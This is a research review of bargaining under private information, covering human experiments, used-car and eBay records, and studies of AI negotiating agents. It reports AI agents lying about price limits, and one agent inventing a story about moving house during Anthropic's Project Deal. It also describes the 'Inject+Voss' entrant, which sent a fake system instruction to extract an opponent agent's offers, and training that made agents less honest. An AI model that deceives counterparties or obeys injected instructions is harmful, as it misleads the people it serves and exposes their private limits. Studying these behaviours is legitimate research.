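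Honesty also depends on how the other side has behaved. *Trust and Truth* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment in which anonymous pairs first played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The same pairs then bargained over a sale in which each knew only their own valuation. Communication substantially increased the surplus captured by pairs who had both cooperated, but made no significant difference if one of them had defected.

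Cooperators whose partners had defected made more aggressive bids and told more lies about their valuations. They were willing to be honest but bluffed because they didn't trust their partners. So the defensive motive for bluffing appears in people's behaviour as well as in theory, and it gives a principal a reason to want a rule that binds both sides.

### An honesty rule that both sides could accept

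Sopher and Sopher also tested something close to a mutual honesty regime. In some sessions, each pair could replace the bidding with a "partnership protocol", based on a proposal by Adam and Ehud Kalai. If both accepted, the buyer reported a value and the seller reported a cost, and each received half the difference between the two reports. If either declined, they made sealed bids as usual.

If a printer is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller 80, honest reports give each side 10. If the buyer reports 90, each side gets 5 and the remaining 10 is lost, so lying can never benefit the liar. This rule works because the experimenter controls the money. In an ordinary sale, a buyer who reported 90 would pay 85 for a printer worth 100 to them and gain 15. Sopher and Sopher accept that the protocol requires both sides' true figures to be revealed after the trade.

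| Condition | Surplus captured | Pairs that accepted the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids only | 73% | – |
| Chat before learning values | 81% | – |
| Chat after learning values | 70% | – |
| Protocol offered before learning values | 87% | 61% |
| Protocol offered after learning values | 82% | 55% |
| Protocol and chat, before learning values | 90% | 56% |
| Protocol and chat, after learning values | 84% | 47% |

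People accepted honesty more often before they knew their own figures, as the theory of choosing rules suggests, though the difference is small for single sessions. Surprisingly many refused at that stage, even though every participant could expect to be a buyer about as often as a seller and had no private information to protect. 61 per cent of pairs accepted, so if the two members of a pair decided independently, about 22 per cent of individual decisions were refusals.

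Some negotiators may have refused the protocol because they preferred to bluff against a partner who was fairly honest anyway. The best possible bluffer would have earned about 8.3 a round, averaged over both roles, against the average offers in the session with sealed bids only. Mutual honesty would have earned the same. A good bluffer therefore lost nothing by refusing, but the partner earned less. Assuming that pairs who accepted the protocol captured all of their surplus, pairs who refused it before learning their values captured only about two thirds of theirs.

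### Adding honest programs to a market of people

A principal who instructs an agent to be honest may worry that others will respond by bluffing harder. Possajennikov and Saran tested this. In half of their conditions, people knew that a computer player had a 25 per cent chance of replacing their partner, and that it would always bid its exact value or ask its exact cost.

People's bids changed very little when they might face an honest program, although in theory they should have become more aggressive. A seller with a cost of 70 who might face an honest bid of 90 has a reason to ask for 90. In the market with costs of 10 or 70, if people had been matched only with each other, 86 per cent of pairs with a surplus of 80 would have traded, compared with 85 per cent when there were no honest programs. For one of the smaller surpluses the share was 53 per cent instead of 55, and for the other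 it was 44 per cent in both cases.

The programs closed deals that people would have missed. Replacing a quarter of the traders on each side with honest programs raises the surplus captured from about 73 to 83 per cent. But the experiment measured total surplus, and the programs had no principals who might have objected to their share. An honest program that bids 90 against an ask of 80 pays 85, whereas a person might have bid 80 and paid 80.

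Possajennikov and Saran also varied the wording. Some participants named a bid or an ask, while others reported their value or cost under the same pricing rules. Some people told the truth more often when asked for a report, but too few did so to change the surplus. Asking negotiators for their limit instead of an offer may therefore get somewhat more honest answers without closing noticeably more deals.

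### A shared interest that one side conceals

When bargaining over several issues, a customer can pretend to want separate invoices in order to give them up later. O'Connor and Carnevale (1997) found in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy* that people come up with this ploy on their own. In their simulated negotiation, both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue. Participants misrepresented their interest in that issue in 28 per cent of the negotiations, and those who did so got favourable results.

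The figure measures how often people used the tactic, not how much joint value it destroyed. As in the invoice example, the loss depends on what the victim gives up in return and whether the deceiver ends up with the outcome neither side wanted.

People can also miss a shared interest without any deception. O'Connor and Carnevale note that negotiators often fail to recognise that they want the same thing. Suppose a customer and a supplier both want monthly invoices, but each assumes that the other prefers a separate invoice for each delivery. Either might honestly propose a compromise in which half the deliveries get separate invoices. If monthly invoicing is worth 20 points to each, each loses 10 under that compromise. A rule against lying would not have prevented the loss, because neither side lied; they needed to ask each other what they wanted.

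The two causes are linked, because a fake concession works only on someone who has misread the situation. Participants used the tactic less often when both sides realised that their interests matched, and more often when they were pursuing only their own gain. Isolating the loss caused by deception would require a comparison group of truthful negotiators, like the one Li and colleagues use for AI agents.

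O'Connor and Carnevale distinguish two forms of the tactic. In one, the negotiator states a false preference. In the other, the negotiator stays silent when the other side offers what both want, and lets it pass as a concession. A ban on misstatement would stop the first form but not the second, which requires no claim. If people switched to silence under such a ban, some of its benefit would be lost.

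### Ten seconds to divide six dollars

In the experiments so far, participants usually had one chance to make an offer. Camerer, Nave and Smith (2018), in *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, let people change their offers continuously. The 110 participants each played 120 rounds with changing partners. In each round, the pair had ten seconds to divide a sum of $1 to $6, but only one of them knew the amount. Each player moved a marker on a screen to show how much the uninformed player should get, and they couldn't send messages. If the markers didn't match in time, both got nothing.

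The informed player's obvious bluff is to act as though the sum is small. Someone with $6 to divide can offer $1 and hold firm, as a person with only $2 might. The uninformed player can make this risky by often refusing low offers, but those refusals also block deals when the sum really is small. Disagreements should therefore be most common when the sum is smallest, and pairs did agree in only 42 per cent of the $1 rounds, compared with 81 per cent of the $6 rounds.

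Overall, 39 per cent of rounds failed and about 32 per cent of the money went unclaimed. This loss was larger than in either of the two equilibria that Camerer and colleagues derive for the game. In one, deals split the sum equally whatever its size, and the predicted deal rates imply a loss of about 24 per cent. In the other, the uninformed player never gets more than $2, and the loss is about 10 per cent. In the $6 rounds that ended in a deal, the informed player kept $3.87 on average, so hiding the size of the sum earned more than an equal split when it worked.

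Bluffing can't account for the whole loss. The time limit was very short, and a deal counted only if the markers stayed together for a second and a half. Camerer and colleagues also cite earlier experiments by Alvin Roth and others in which pairs failed to agree 10 to 20 per cent of the time, even though they had no private information that should have prevented a deal. Many of those pairs disagreed about what was fair. The points they were dividing were worth more money to one side, and each side wanted to split either the points or the money equally, depending on which gave them more.

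More than half of the deals came in the last two seconds, so people spent most of the available time holding out. Practice raised the deal rate only slightly, by about 3.5 percentage points in the second half of the session. The chance of a deal was about 5.5 percentage points lower for each extra dollar that the uninformed player demanded at the start.

Camerer and colleagues could also forecast failures from the early moves. A statistical model given only the history of offers predicted disagreement about as well as one given the sum at stake, and combining the two worked better. A marketplace with access to offers but not limits might use a similar model to spot negotiations that are about to fail and propose a compromise. But agents that expected such a proposal might hold out for it.

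Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015) tested the kind of stubbornness that Abreu and Gul describe. Their experiments included immovable bargainers, and the other participants imitated them, as the theory predicts. Bargainers who really can't concede therefore make it possible for everyone else to bluff by imitating them, and tightly restricted AI agents could have the same effect.

### Replacing people with programs

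People sometimes do better than the theory predicts and sometimes worse, and AI agents could change both results. In silent bidding, people captured about 73 per cent of the possible gains from trade, while the best equilibrium gives 84 per cent. Two programs that followed that equilibrium's smooth bidding rules would do better than the participants in Sopher and Sopher's first session, without being any more honest.

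The comparison is reversed when people negotiate in conversation. Part of their success seems to come from discomfort about lying and from trust in someone they have met. In *Behind the Screens*, Backstrom, Eckel and colleagues (2023) tested the Coase theorem, which holds that people who can bargain freely will choose the option with the largest total gain. When people bargained through digital media instead of face to face, the share of efficient decisions fell by 22.5 percentage points and self-regarding behaviour more than quadrupled. The effect persisted as participants gained experience.

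AI agents already bargain through text, and they may not share people's reluctance to tell a large lie. Sopher and Sopher suggest that honesty may come more easily to people because deceiving and suspecting others takes mental effort. That reason doesn't apply to a program that can write "I can't go below 95" as easily as "I can't go below 80".

A developer could try to build the missing honesty into the agent. If Saran's explanation is right, only some agents would need it, because a small share of honest agents can restrain the others. Those agents would have to stay honest after their principals had written their own instructions, and the other agents would have to believe that some agents are honest.

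If no agents are honest, the theoretical limit applies again. In the printer market, people who did as well as McGinn and colleagues' participants would realise 9.8 of the average surplus of 10 per meeting, while purely self-interested agents would realise at most 8.44, however fluently they wrote.

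## Records of real bargaining, by people and by AI agents

To measure lost surplus in a real market, a researcher has to infer both sides' reservation prices from their offers, refusals and sales. Few economists have tried this, and Larsen notes in *The losses from failed negotiations* that nearly every study of real bargaining assumes people never miss a worthwhile deal.

### What an offer gives away

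Suppose the printer's buyer offers 85, the seller counters with 95, and the buyer walks away. If neither side would propose or accept a price that makes it worse off, the buyer values the printer at 85 or more, and the seller's limit is 95 or less. If the buyer also wouldn't walk away from a price that benefits it, its value is at most 95. The buyer's value might be 94 and the seller's limit 80, in which case they lost a surplus of 14, or the value might be 86 and the limit 94, in which case no price would have benefited both.

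Thousands of similar records can narrow the possibilities, especially if the researcher has another source of information about one side. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* gets that information from auctions, using records from six American wholesale used-car auction houses between 2007 and 2010. Each seller gave the auction house a secret reserve price, and dealers then bid. If the highest bid was below the reserve, the highest bidder could negotiate with the seller, usually by phone through the auction house. The auction price was the buyer's first offer.

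A bidder can be expected to stay in until the price reaches the most they would pay, so the auction ends when the second-last bidder drops out. Researchers can therefore estimate how much the winners valued the cars from the final prices and the number of bidders.

The secret reserve price doesn't reveal the seller's real limit. Dealers who sold their car by accepting the auction price had set an average reserve of $7,132 but accepted an average of $6,003. Sellers' responses to the auction price are better evidence of their limits. A seller who accepts has a limit at or below that price, and one who walks away has a limit at or above it. The limit of a seller who makes a counter-offer could be on either side. For example, when the auction price was $1,000 lower than the car's features would predict, the responses implied that between 56 and 80 per cent of sellers had a limit below the auction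 price.

### Used cars

The two sides realised between 77 and 83 per cent of the available surplus on dealers' cars and lost the rest, between $422 and $1,139 per negotiation. On cars from banks, rental companies and other large owners, they realised between 80 and 88 per cent. About 35 per cent of negotiations failed in each group, and a deal had been possible in roughly half to two thirds of those failures.

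The results are ranges because the sellers' limits are uncertain. The upper end of the loss also assumes that no seller walked away from a price that was actually acceptable to them. If some did, the true loss could be larger.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem explains very little of the used-car losses, even though mutual bluffing in the printer market destroys at least 15.6 per cent of the surplus. Given both sides' private information, the best possible procedure for the used-car market would lose only $9 to $59 per negotiation, less than 3 per cent of the surplus. Half of all meetings in the printer market offer no surplus, whereas at least 82 per cent of pairs in the car negotiations had something to gain, so there was much less doubt about whether a deal was worth pursuing.

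Most of the loss must therefore come from the way people bargained. The traders may have settled into one of the many inefficient equilibria, or exchanging offers by phone may be wasteful however people play. The ideal procedure may also be too complicated for real traders to use.

A much simpler rule, under which the seller names one final price and the buyer can only accept or refuse it, would do almost as well as the best procedure. The average surplus would be $2,344 to $4,999, compared with $2,397 to $5,029. But the buyer's average gain would fall from at least $822 to at most $649, so buyers would have reason to reject the rule unless sellers compensated them, even though it would recover most of the lost surplus.

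How the negotiations ended suggests that bluffing between buyer and seller can't explain every failure. Among dealers' cars, about 60 per cent of failed negotiations ended when the seller's side rejected the auction price without naming another. That price was set when the last rival bidder dropped out, so the buyer hadn't chosen it as a low offer. Another 34 per cent ended when the buyer refused the seller's first counter-offer, which could well have been a bluff.

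Some of the outright rejections may have come from the auctioneer, who can turn down a price on an absent seller's behalf if it is far below the reserve. A seller who had inflated the reserve could then lose a good sale because the auctioneer believed the figure.

The auction probably saved many deals by matching each seller with the highest bidder. In a simulation in which the seller negotiated with a random buyer instead, the loss rose to between 39 and 45 per cent. Two agents that negotiate without an auction may be closer to the simulated case.

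### Bargaining on eBay

In *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, Freyberger and Larsen (2024) examined 12,012 eBay negotiations over 36 products, mostly used electronics. The seller listed a fixed price, and a buyer could pay it or offer less. Each side could then make up to three offers.

No auction revealed the buyers' values, so Freyberger and Larsen relied on assumptions about opening offers. Suppose two sellers list the same phone at $300. One accepts $200, while the other fails to reach a deal with a buyer who offered $290. If a higher opening offer at the same list price means a larger surplus, a deal must have been possible in the second case too.

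For the most popular phone, 27.6 per cent of negotiations ended in a sale, but at least 50.8 per cent could have, so at least 46 per cent of the worthwhile deals failed. Across the 36 products, this minimum ranged from 18 to 54 per cent, with a median of 37 per cent.

| Market | Surplus realised | Worthwhile deals that failed | Failed negotiations in which a deal was possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars sold by dealers | 77–83% | 21–26% | 49–64% |
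| Used cars sold by large owners | 80–88% | – | 58–69% |
| eBay, median product | – | At least 37% | – |
| eBay, most popular phone | – | At least 46% | At least 32% |

The two right-hand columns are easy to confuse. On eBay, most negotiations over the phone failed, and many of those had no surplus to lose. The study doesn't estimate how much surplus the missed deals would have produced. If those surpluses were mostly small, as in the printer market, the share of surplus lost would be well below 37 per cent.

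The 37 per cent estimate also depends on an assumption about how much an opening offer reveals. If we assume only that a higher offer makes a larger surplus more likely, the phone records are consistent with almost no missed deals. Freyberger and Larsen prefer the stronger assumption because it gives useful estimates and the data don't contradict it. They were able to reject an even stronger one, that sellers with higher list prices always have higher limits.

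People in these negotiations often conceded very little. When there was no sale, the buyer's best offer averaged 64 per cent of the list price and the seller's lowest price averaged 98 per cent. Sales closed at an average of 84 per cent, so many sellers would evidently take much less than they asked.

Bargainers can also gain by starting far from a reasonable price. Backus and Tadelis (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, report that eBay users often propose the midpoint between the last two offers, and that the other side is more likely to accept it than a slightly more generous offer. If the printer is listed at 120, a buyer who opens at 60 instead of 80 can next propose a midpoint of 90 instead of 100.

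Some eBay sellers used a very simple automated agent, a site feature that accepted any offer above one price and rejected any below another, both set secretly by the seller. At least 30 per cent of worthwhile deals failed when sellers used this feature, compared with at least 36 per cent when they didn't. A seller who sees an acceptable offer may be tempted to ask for more and lose the buyer, whereas the software accepts it at once. The comparison covers only eight products, and the sellers who chose the feature may have been readier to agree anyway. Because both figures are minimums, the true difference could be larger, smaller or reversed.

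Experience didn't seem to help buyers avoid failed deals. The minimum failure rate was 35.5 per cent for experienced buyers and 31.4 per cent for others. Freyberger and Larsen suggest that experienced buyers may be better at pressing for a larger share, which makes more deals fail.

Better evidence on messages comes from eBay's German site, which began letting users attach text to their offers in May 2016. The change reached desktop users long before mobile users, so Backus and Tadelis could compare the two groups. Negotiations became 7 per cent more likely to succeed for people who sent a message. The effect took about four weeks to develop fully, apparently because sellers were learning what to write. Experienced sellers were polite but not effusive, and mentioned fees buyers might not expect. So the improvement may have come partly from useful facts about the sale, not only from talk about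 limits.

### Round prices as a signal

The same marketplace provides evidence that a claim nobody can check may still be informative. A seller who lists a camera at $300 instead of $299 doesn't promise to accept less. But Backus and colleagues found that items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8 to 12 per cent lower and were 15 to 25 per cent more likely to sell. In an earlier draft of the study, *Cheap Talk, Round Numbers, and the Economics of Negotiation* (2015), Backus, Blake and Tadelis report that the offers also arrived 6 to 11 days sooner.

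When buyers offered the same fraction of the list price, sellers with round prices accepted more often than other sellers. Carelessness could explain why these sellers choose round prices and lose money by it, but it should not make them more willing to settle. Buyers also clicked on round-priced listings more often in the search results, as they would if they expected a better deal.

The trade-off gives sellers a reason to signal honestly, as it did for agents who said "keen" before bidding. A patient seller who set a round price would get lower offers in exchange for speed they don't need, and an impatient seller who set a precise price would wait longer and risk finding no buyer.

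The signal is crude, since it suggests only that a seller is ready to compromise and doesn't reveal the seller's limit. It could also lose its meaning if AI agents wrote the listings. An agent that used round numbers by default would make its principal look impatient, and buyers would eventually stop treating round prices as a sign of impatience.

### A week of trading by Claude

The fullest record of AI agents trading with one another for real people comes from Project Deal, which Anthropic ran in December 2025. For a week, agents based on its model Claude bought and sold 69 employees' belongings. Each employee had $100 to spend and received the balance after the trades as a gift card.

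The agents' instructions came from interviews that lasted less than ten minutes each and also covered the lowest price a seller would accept. One employee asked for an agent that would be "nice and not a haggler", and another told theirs to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". The agents then posted listings and haggled in ordinary language without human approval. They made 186 deals from more than 500 items, worth just over $4,000 in total.

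One employee, Rowan, asked for an agent with the style of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. The agent posted that it was looking for a bicycle and had up to $100 to spend. When another agent offered an old folding bike for $75, Rowan's agent replied that it "ain't got much" and proposed $55. They settled at $65. The reply could have misled the seller about Rowan's limit, although the agent had already posted its budget. Claiming to be poor also fit the style Rowan had requested, so it's hard to say whether the agent was bluffing or just playing the character.

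Aggressive instructions brought no clear benefit. Sellers who asked their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking price, the difference was about $1 and not statistically significant. Their items were not significantly more likely to sell, and buyers who gave aggressive instructions didn't pay less.

Anthropic doubts that the agents were bad at following instructions, since they kept up styles like the cowboy's very well. But it didn't assign the bargaining styles at random, and it used Claude to decide which employees had asked for aggression. A modest effect could also have gone undetected. The result doesn't show whether bluffing is profitable, because an instruction to bargain hard is different from an instruction to misstate a limit.

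A stronger model had a clearer effect. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and only one run led to real exchanges. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In these mixed runs, employees with Opus made about two more deals each than those with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. A Haiku agent sold the folding bike to the same buyer for $38.

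The price differences moved surplus from one employee to another without changing the total. The extra deals may have created surplus, but some may have replaced sales by another employee's agent. Employees hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what their Haiku agent had done.

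The agents also made mistakes unrelated to haggling. One bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, probably because the interview hadn't covered what he had at home. Another, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, invented a story about having just moved house. The story didn't misrepresent a limit or a priority, so a rule aimed only at bluffs would not cover it.

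Anthropic didn't measure how much surplus the agents missed. Most of the listed items didn't sell in the real run, but that alone is weak evidence of missed surplus, because there may have been no buyer willing to pay the seller's minimum. Even a count of the worthwhile deals the agents missed wouldn't show that bluffing was the cause, since they might have overlooked a listing or stopped negotiating too soon.

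Neither the human records nor Project Deal includes a comparison group bound to honesty. Such a comparison would be much easier to make with AI agents. Anthropic had already run the same people's goods and instructions through the market several times, and it could have added a run in which every agent was forbidden to misstate its principal's limits.

### Company purchasing agents

Companies' use of AI agents for purchasing is a larger commercial application, but there is less public evidence about it. Liang and Xu say that Walmart uses agents with thousands of suppliers, citing the website of Pactum, the company that provides the agents. They also cite vendors' websites for similar systems at Boeing and BP. Erdogan and colleagues cite a separate 2022 publication for Walmart's use of automated supplier negotiation. These sources support the claim that companies use such systems, but they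 don't establish how much surplus the systems create or lose.

Most of these agents negotiate with human suppliers, so the results may not carry over to negotiations with a supplier's AI agent. A company's approval rules can also block a deal. If a purchasing agent refuses a price of 95, the record may not show whether it was holding out for a better price or had no authority to accept.

A company that studied its own records would know its agent's mandate but not the supplier's limit. If both sides used agents on one platform, the platform could compare the two mandates and count the failed negotiations in which the mandates overlapped. It would still miss cases where a principal had given its agent a stricter limit than its real one, as the car sellers did with their reserve prices.

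## Experiments with AI agents told or trained to win

In 2017, Lewis and colleagues trained programs to haggle over small sets of objects, and the programs learned to feign interest in an object that had no value to them so they could concede it later. Current language models bluff without special training, as long as a prompt gives them a limit and tells them to get a good price. In most experiments from 2025 and 2026, two such agents still reach a deal nearly every time. The rate depends on what the agents know and what they were told or trained to do.

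### Bluffing agents that still close the sale

Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five language models bargain over ten groceries, such as rice, soap and canned tuna, each against a copy of itself. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and a price at the same time, and the prices worked as in the sealed-bid game. Each model played 320 negotiations. Both agents knew the other's limit in 80 of them, neither did in another 80, and only one did in the other 160.

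All five models averaged below 2 for honesty, where a score of 2 means that an agent withholds information without misleading anyone. The averages ran from 1.11 for Claude Opus 4.7 to about 1.36 for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B. Yet the models reached a deal in 97.5 to 100 per cent of negotiations in every condition, and 11 of the 1,600 negotiations failed. When both agents' limits were private, so that both could bluff, 2 of 400 failed.

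| Model | Deals closed, limits known | Deals closed, limits private | Rounds, limits known | Rounds, limits private | Honesty, limits private (seller / buyer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 3.75 | 4.34 | 1.20 / 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 97.5% | 4.61 | 4.83 | 0.96 / 1.45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.8% | 100% | 3.77 | 3.95 | 1.27 / 1.79 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 4.64 | 4.59 | 1.23 / 1.81 |
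| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.8% | 100% | 2.84 | 2.29 | 1.35 / 1.66 |

When both limits were private, the bluffs also nearly cancelled out in the price. For the two Claude models and GPT-5.2, the gap between the seller's gain and the buyer's was at most 6 per cent of the surplus. Sellers gained more than buyers by 12 per cent of the surplus with GPT-5.5 and by 19 per cent with Qwen.

Even the agents best placed to bluff didn't gain from it. The buyer took 58 to 70 per cent of the surplus when only the seller knew both sides' limits, and the seller took 62 to 68 per cent when only the buyer knew them. Theory predicts that the informed side will take the larger share. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the informed agents' false claims weren't credible enough to move the price, while the uninformed agents opened with extreme offers that pulled the informed ones towards them. The other side can't doubt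 an offer as it can a claim, because an offer doesn't assert anything.

Honest agents didn't always lose much money either. In one sale of bananas, a GPT-5.2 seller told the buyer its exact minimum, $1.20, and went on asking for more. The buyer, whose limit was $2.00, paid $1.55, so the seller kept 35 cents of the 80-cent surplus. A single sale proves little, but unlike Liu's scripted opponent, this buyer did not insist on paying only the disclosed minimum.

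### When the agents can tell that a deal exists

The experiment made agreement unusually easy. Miceli-Barone and colleagues drew each seller's limit from the lower half of a price range and each buyer's from the upper half. For rice, sellers' limits ran from $1.20 to $2.10 and buyers' from $2.10 to $3.00, and each agent's prompt gave the range for any limit the agent didn't know. A price of $2.10 was therefore acceptable to every possible pair, and either agent could have worked this out.

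Such a market is the main exception to Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. The agents also lost nothing by waiting, so they could bluff for several rounds and then settle. The near-absence of impasse is therefore weak evidence about sales in which neither side knows whether any price would be acceptable to both.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, a study led from Yale University, tested five models, all from 2025 or earlier, in 15,000 negotiations over goods from Craigslist and Amazon listings. In a third of the listings, the seller's lowest acceptable price was above the buyer's highest, so the right result was to walk away. The agents took turns for up to ten rounds and could look up past prices.

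The models closed between 86.4 and 98.0 per cent of worthwhile deals as buyers and between 91.7 and 95.6 per cent as sellers. Averaged over all pairings, about 6 per cent of worthwhile deals failed, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of the grocery sales. This failure rate is still far below the 44 per cent expected when two bluffers play the best sealed-bid equilibrium. However, the two rates are not directly comparable, because sealed bids allow only one attempt and many of the Yale listings had a wide gap between the buyer's and seller's limits.

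The boldest opening offers didn't cause these failures. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at three times its limit, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. But o3 closed the most sales of any seller, 95.6 per cent, and took 77 per cent of the surplus. It also conceded fastest, giving up 55 per cent of its remaining margin each round. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up only 43 per cent each round. It took almost as large a share of the surplus as o3 but closed the fewest sales.

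A seller of the printer with a limit of 80 that behaved like o3 would open at 240 and then ask 152, 112 and 95. One that opened at 160 and conceded at Gemini's pace would then ask 126, 106 and 95. Both reach the same price after three concessions, so the size of the first exaggeration matters less than how quickly the agent concedes.

As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest and bargained for the fewest rounds, yet it had the lowest deal rate, 86.4 per cent, as well as the smallest share of the surplus, 24.3 per cent. Five models are too few to show which habit caused which result.

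Pressure sometimes led to sales that should not have happened. In listings where no worthwhile deal existed, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss 11.5 per cent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 9.5 per cent of the time. Suppose the printer's buyer values it at 75 and bullies a seller with a limit of 80 into accepting 70. The buyer gains 5 and the seller loses 10, leaving them 5 worse off together. This sale would still count as a success if only agreements were counted.

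### Slow deals and a setting for patience

Liang and Xu studied how long agents took to reach a deal as well as whether they reached one. They ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer that knew the demand for a product bargained over both quantity and payment with a seller that didn't. The agents agreed in 98.9 per cent of cases and captured 95.4 per cent of the highest possible surplus, before accounting for delay.

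The AI agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for perfectly rational bargainers in Liang and Xu's benchmark equilibrium. Under the discount rates that Liang and Xu assumed as a stress test, the delay reduced the surplus by 21 to 34 per cent. This loss arises only where waiting makes a deal worth much less.

The providers' most capable models took longer to negotiate than their weakest ones (3.25 rounds against 2.75), but they captured 98.9 per cent of the surplus, compared with 91.0 per cent. The quantity in the contract determines how much surplus there is to share, and the stronger models seem to have used the extra rounds to find a better quantity. A long negotiation between AI agents is therefore weak evidence of posturing.

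Liang and Xu's prompts also told the agents how quickly each side's gains would shrink. These figures accounted for 90 per cent of the variation that the experiment deliberately produced in how the agents divided the surplus. A principal can set the figure freely, so a company that loses 20 per cent of a deal's value with each round could tell its agent that it loses 5 per cent, and the agent would bargain as if that were true. Liang and Xu found that choosing the figure well raised the principal's real payoff, although the best choice depended on the role and the model.

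This lets a principal bluff through a truthful agent. If the principal makes up the patience level in the prompt, the agent can report it accurately without lying. Cramton and Dees list time pressure among the things negotiators misstate, so a rule against bluffing would have to cover prompts as well as messages. If both principals exaggerated their patience equally, neither should gain much advantage over the other, and the agents might take longer to settle because both would believe they would lose little by waiting. Liang and Xu's results make this plausible, but it is only an inference.

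The split also depended on the model. When two copies of the same model bargained under the same kind of prompt, buyers took an average of 40 per cent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. When Liang and Xu removed conversation and allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent between two copies of GPT-5-mini, but fell with Google's models.

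### Ruthless agents and lying agents

An experimenter can test the effect of instructions by keeping the model fixed and varying the prompt. In an international competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues had people write prompts for negotiating agents and ran every agent on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The agents negotiated with one another over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. They completed more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

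Many entrants expected a hard-nosed agent to win. One of them wrote "The Art of the Deal", an agent told to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents routinely walked away from it, and because a failed sale earns nothing, it also struggled to claim value. If such an agent took 16 of the printer's surplus of 20 but closed only half its sales, it would average 8, less than the 10 it would get from an even split every time. The other side would average 2.

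The same pattern held across the competition. Vaccaro and colleagues used a language model to rate how much warmth and dominance each prompt called for. Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals in all the scenarios, and they also earned more points in the rental and job negotiations. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents claimed less and dominant agents claimed more. Warmth no longer made a significant difference to the joint value in those negotiations, so coldness did harm mainly by preventing deals.

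The competition didn't measure honesty, and a warm agent isn't necessarily an honest one. "Therapist 2.0", one of the successful agents, had instructions to build rapport and then use whatever it learned to extract as much value as possible. The overall winner, "NegoMate", prepared its limits and priorities before each negotiation and kept that reasoning hidden. Vaccaro and colleagues report that it ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value and that its opponents gave it the second-highest rating of any agent, so hiding its plans evidently didn't prevent good trades.

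Another entrant, "Inject+Voss", did not have to guess the other side's limit. It sent a message that looked like a system instruction, asking the opposing agent to list its opening, middle and final offers and assuring it that nobody else would see the answer. It claimed a great deal of value, but its opponents' ratings put it in the bottom 12 per cent. If agents fall for such tricks, a principal's limit may not be private.

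The ruthless agent's failure also depended on its opponents being free to leave. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, cautions that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. A supplier with a single customer may put up with a ruthless buyer, in which case the tactic shifts the price without destroying any surplus.

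Rejections alone are also a poor measure of lost value. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical programs in a multiplayer trading game. The statistical programs, which updated their estimates by Bayes' rule, earned the most even though their aggressive proposals were often refused. The language models earned about as much as the people, but preferred cautious trades. A refusal does little harm if the player can propose another trade afterwards, but it ends the bargaining if the other side leaves.

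Direct evidence on lying comes from *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which set 13 models against one another in business-school exercises where they negotiated over a price, a job and a licence. A language model judged whether each agent lied. Lie rates ranged from about 11 per cent for Grok 4 to 40 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, with GPT-5.2 at 34 per cent. Several models lied far more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had a lie rate of 23 per cent in negotiations over several issues and 50 per cent in those over price alone.

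Agents that lied more often than their counterparts tended to get a slightly larger share. Zhu and colleagues' estimate implies that if one side always lied and the other never did, the liar would get an extra 3.2 percentage points of the surplus, or about 0.65 of the printer's 20. This is an association, and lying agents may have been better or tougher bargainers in other ways. The estimate depends on the difference in how often the two sides lie, so it predicts no advantage for either when both lie equally often.

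The agents the judge rated as having the better reputation took a smaller share, by a similar margin. This counts as a weakness in a one-off tournament, but two companies that expect to deal with each other again might not see it as one.

### Training for profit

A developer can go beyond prompting and train a model on the results of its own negotiations. In reinforcement learning, software runs many negotiations and adjusts the model to repeat whatever scored well. Miceli-Barone and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using two different training algorithms. An agent's score was its share of the surplus, or zero if the sale failed, with no separate reward for lying.

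In the sales where only the seller knew both sides' limits, training only the seller raised prices by 35 or 47 per cent of the surplus, depending on the algorithm. The seller's honesty score fell by 0.44 or 0.72 points. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell by 13 or 28 percentage points, although a worthwhile deal was possible in every one. With the more aggressive seller, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average.

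Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained one model to play both roles against itself. In sales where both sides' limits were private, the trained seller's honesty fell by 0.24 or 0.43 points and prices moved in the seller's favour by 15 or 23 per cent of the surplus, so the model had not learned to split it evenly. The main account of this experiment gives a loss in total gains of up to 0.14 of the surplus when the trained agents met each other. In the detailed results, however, the 0.14 loss occurred when a jointly trained seller faced an untrained buyer, and the loss between two trained agents was about 0.08. In the printer example, where the surplus is 20, these losses would be 2.8 and 1.6.

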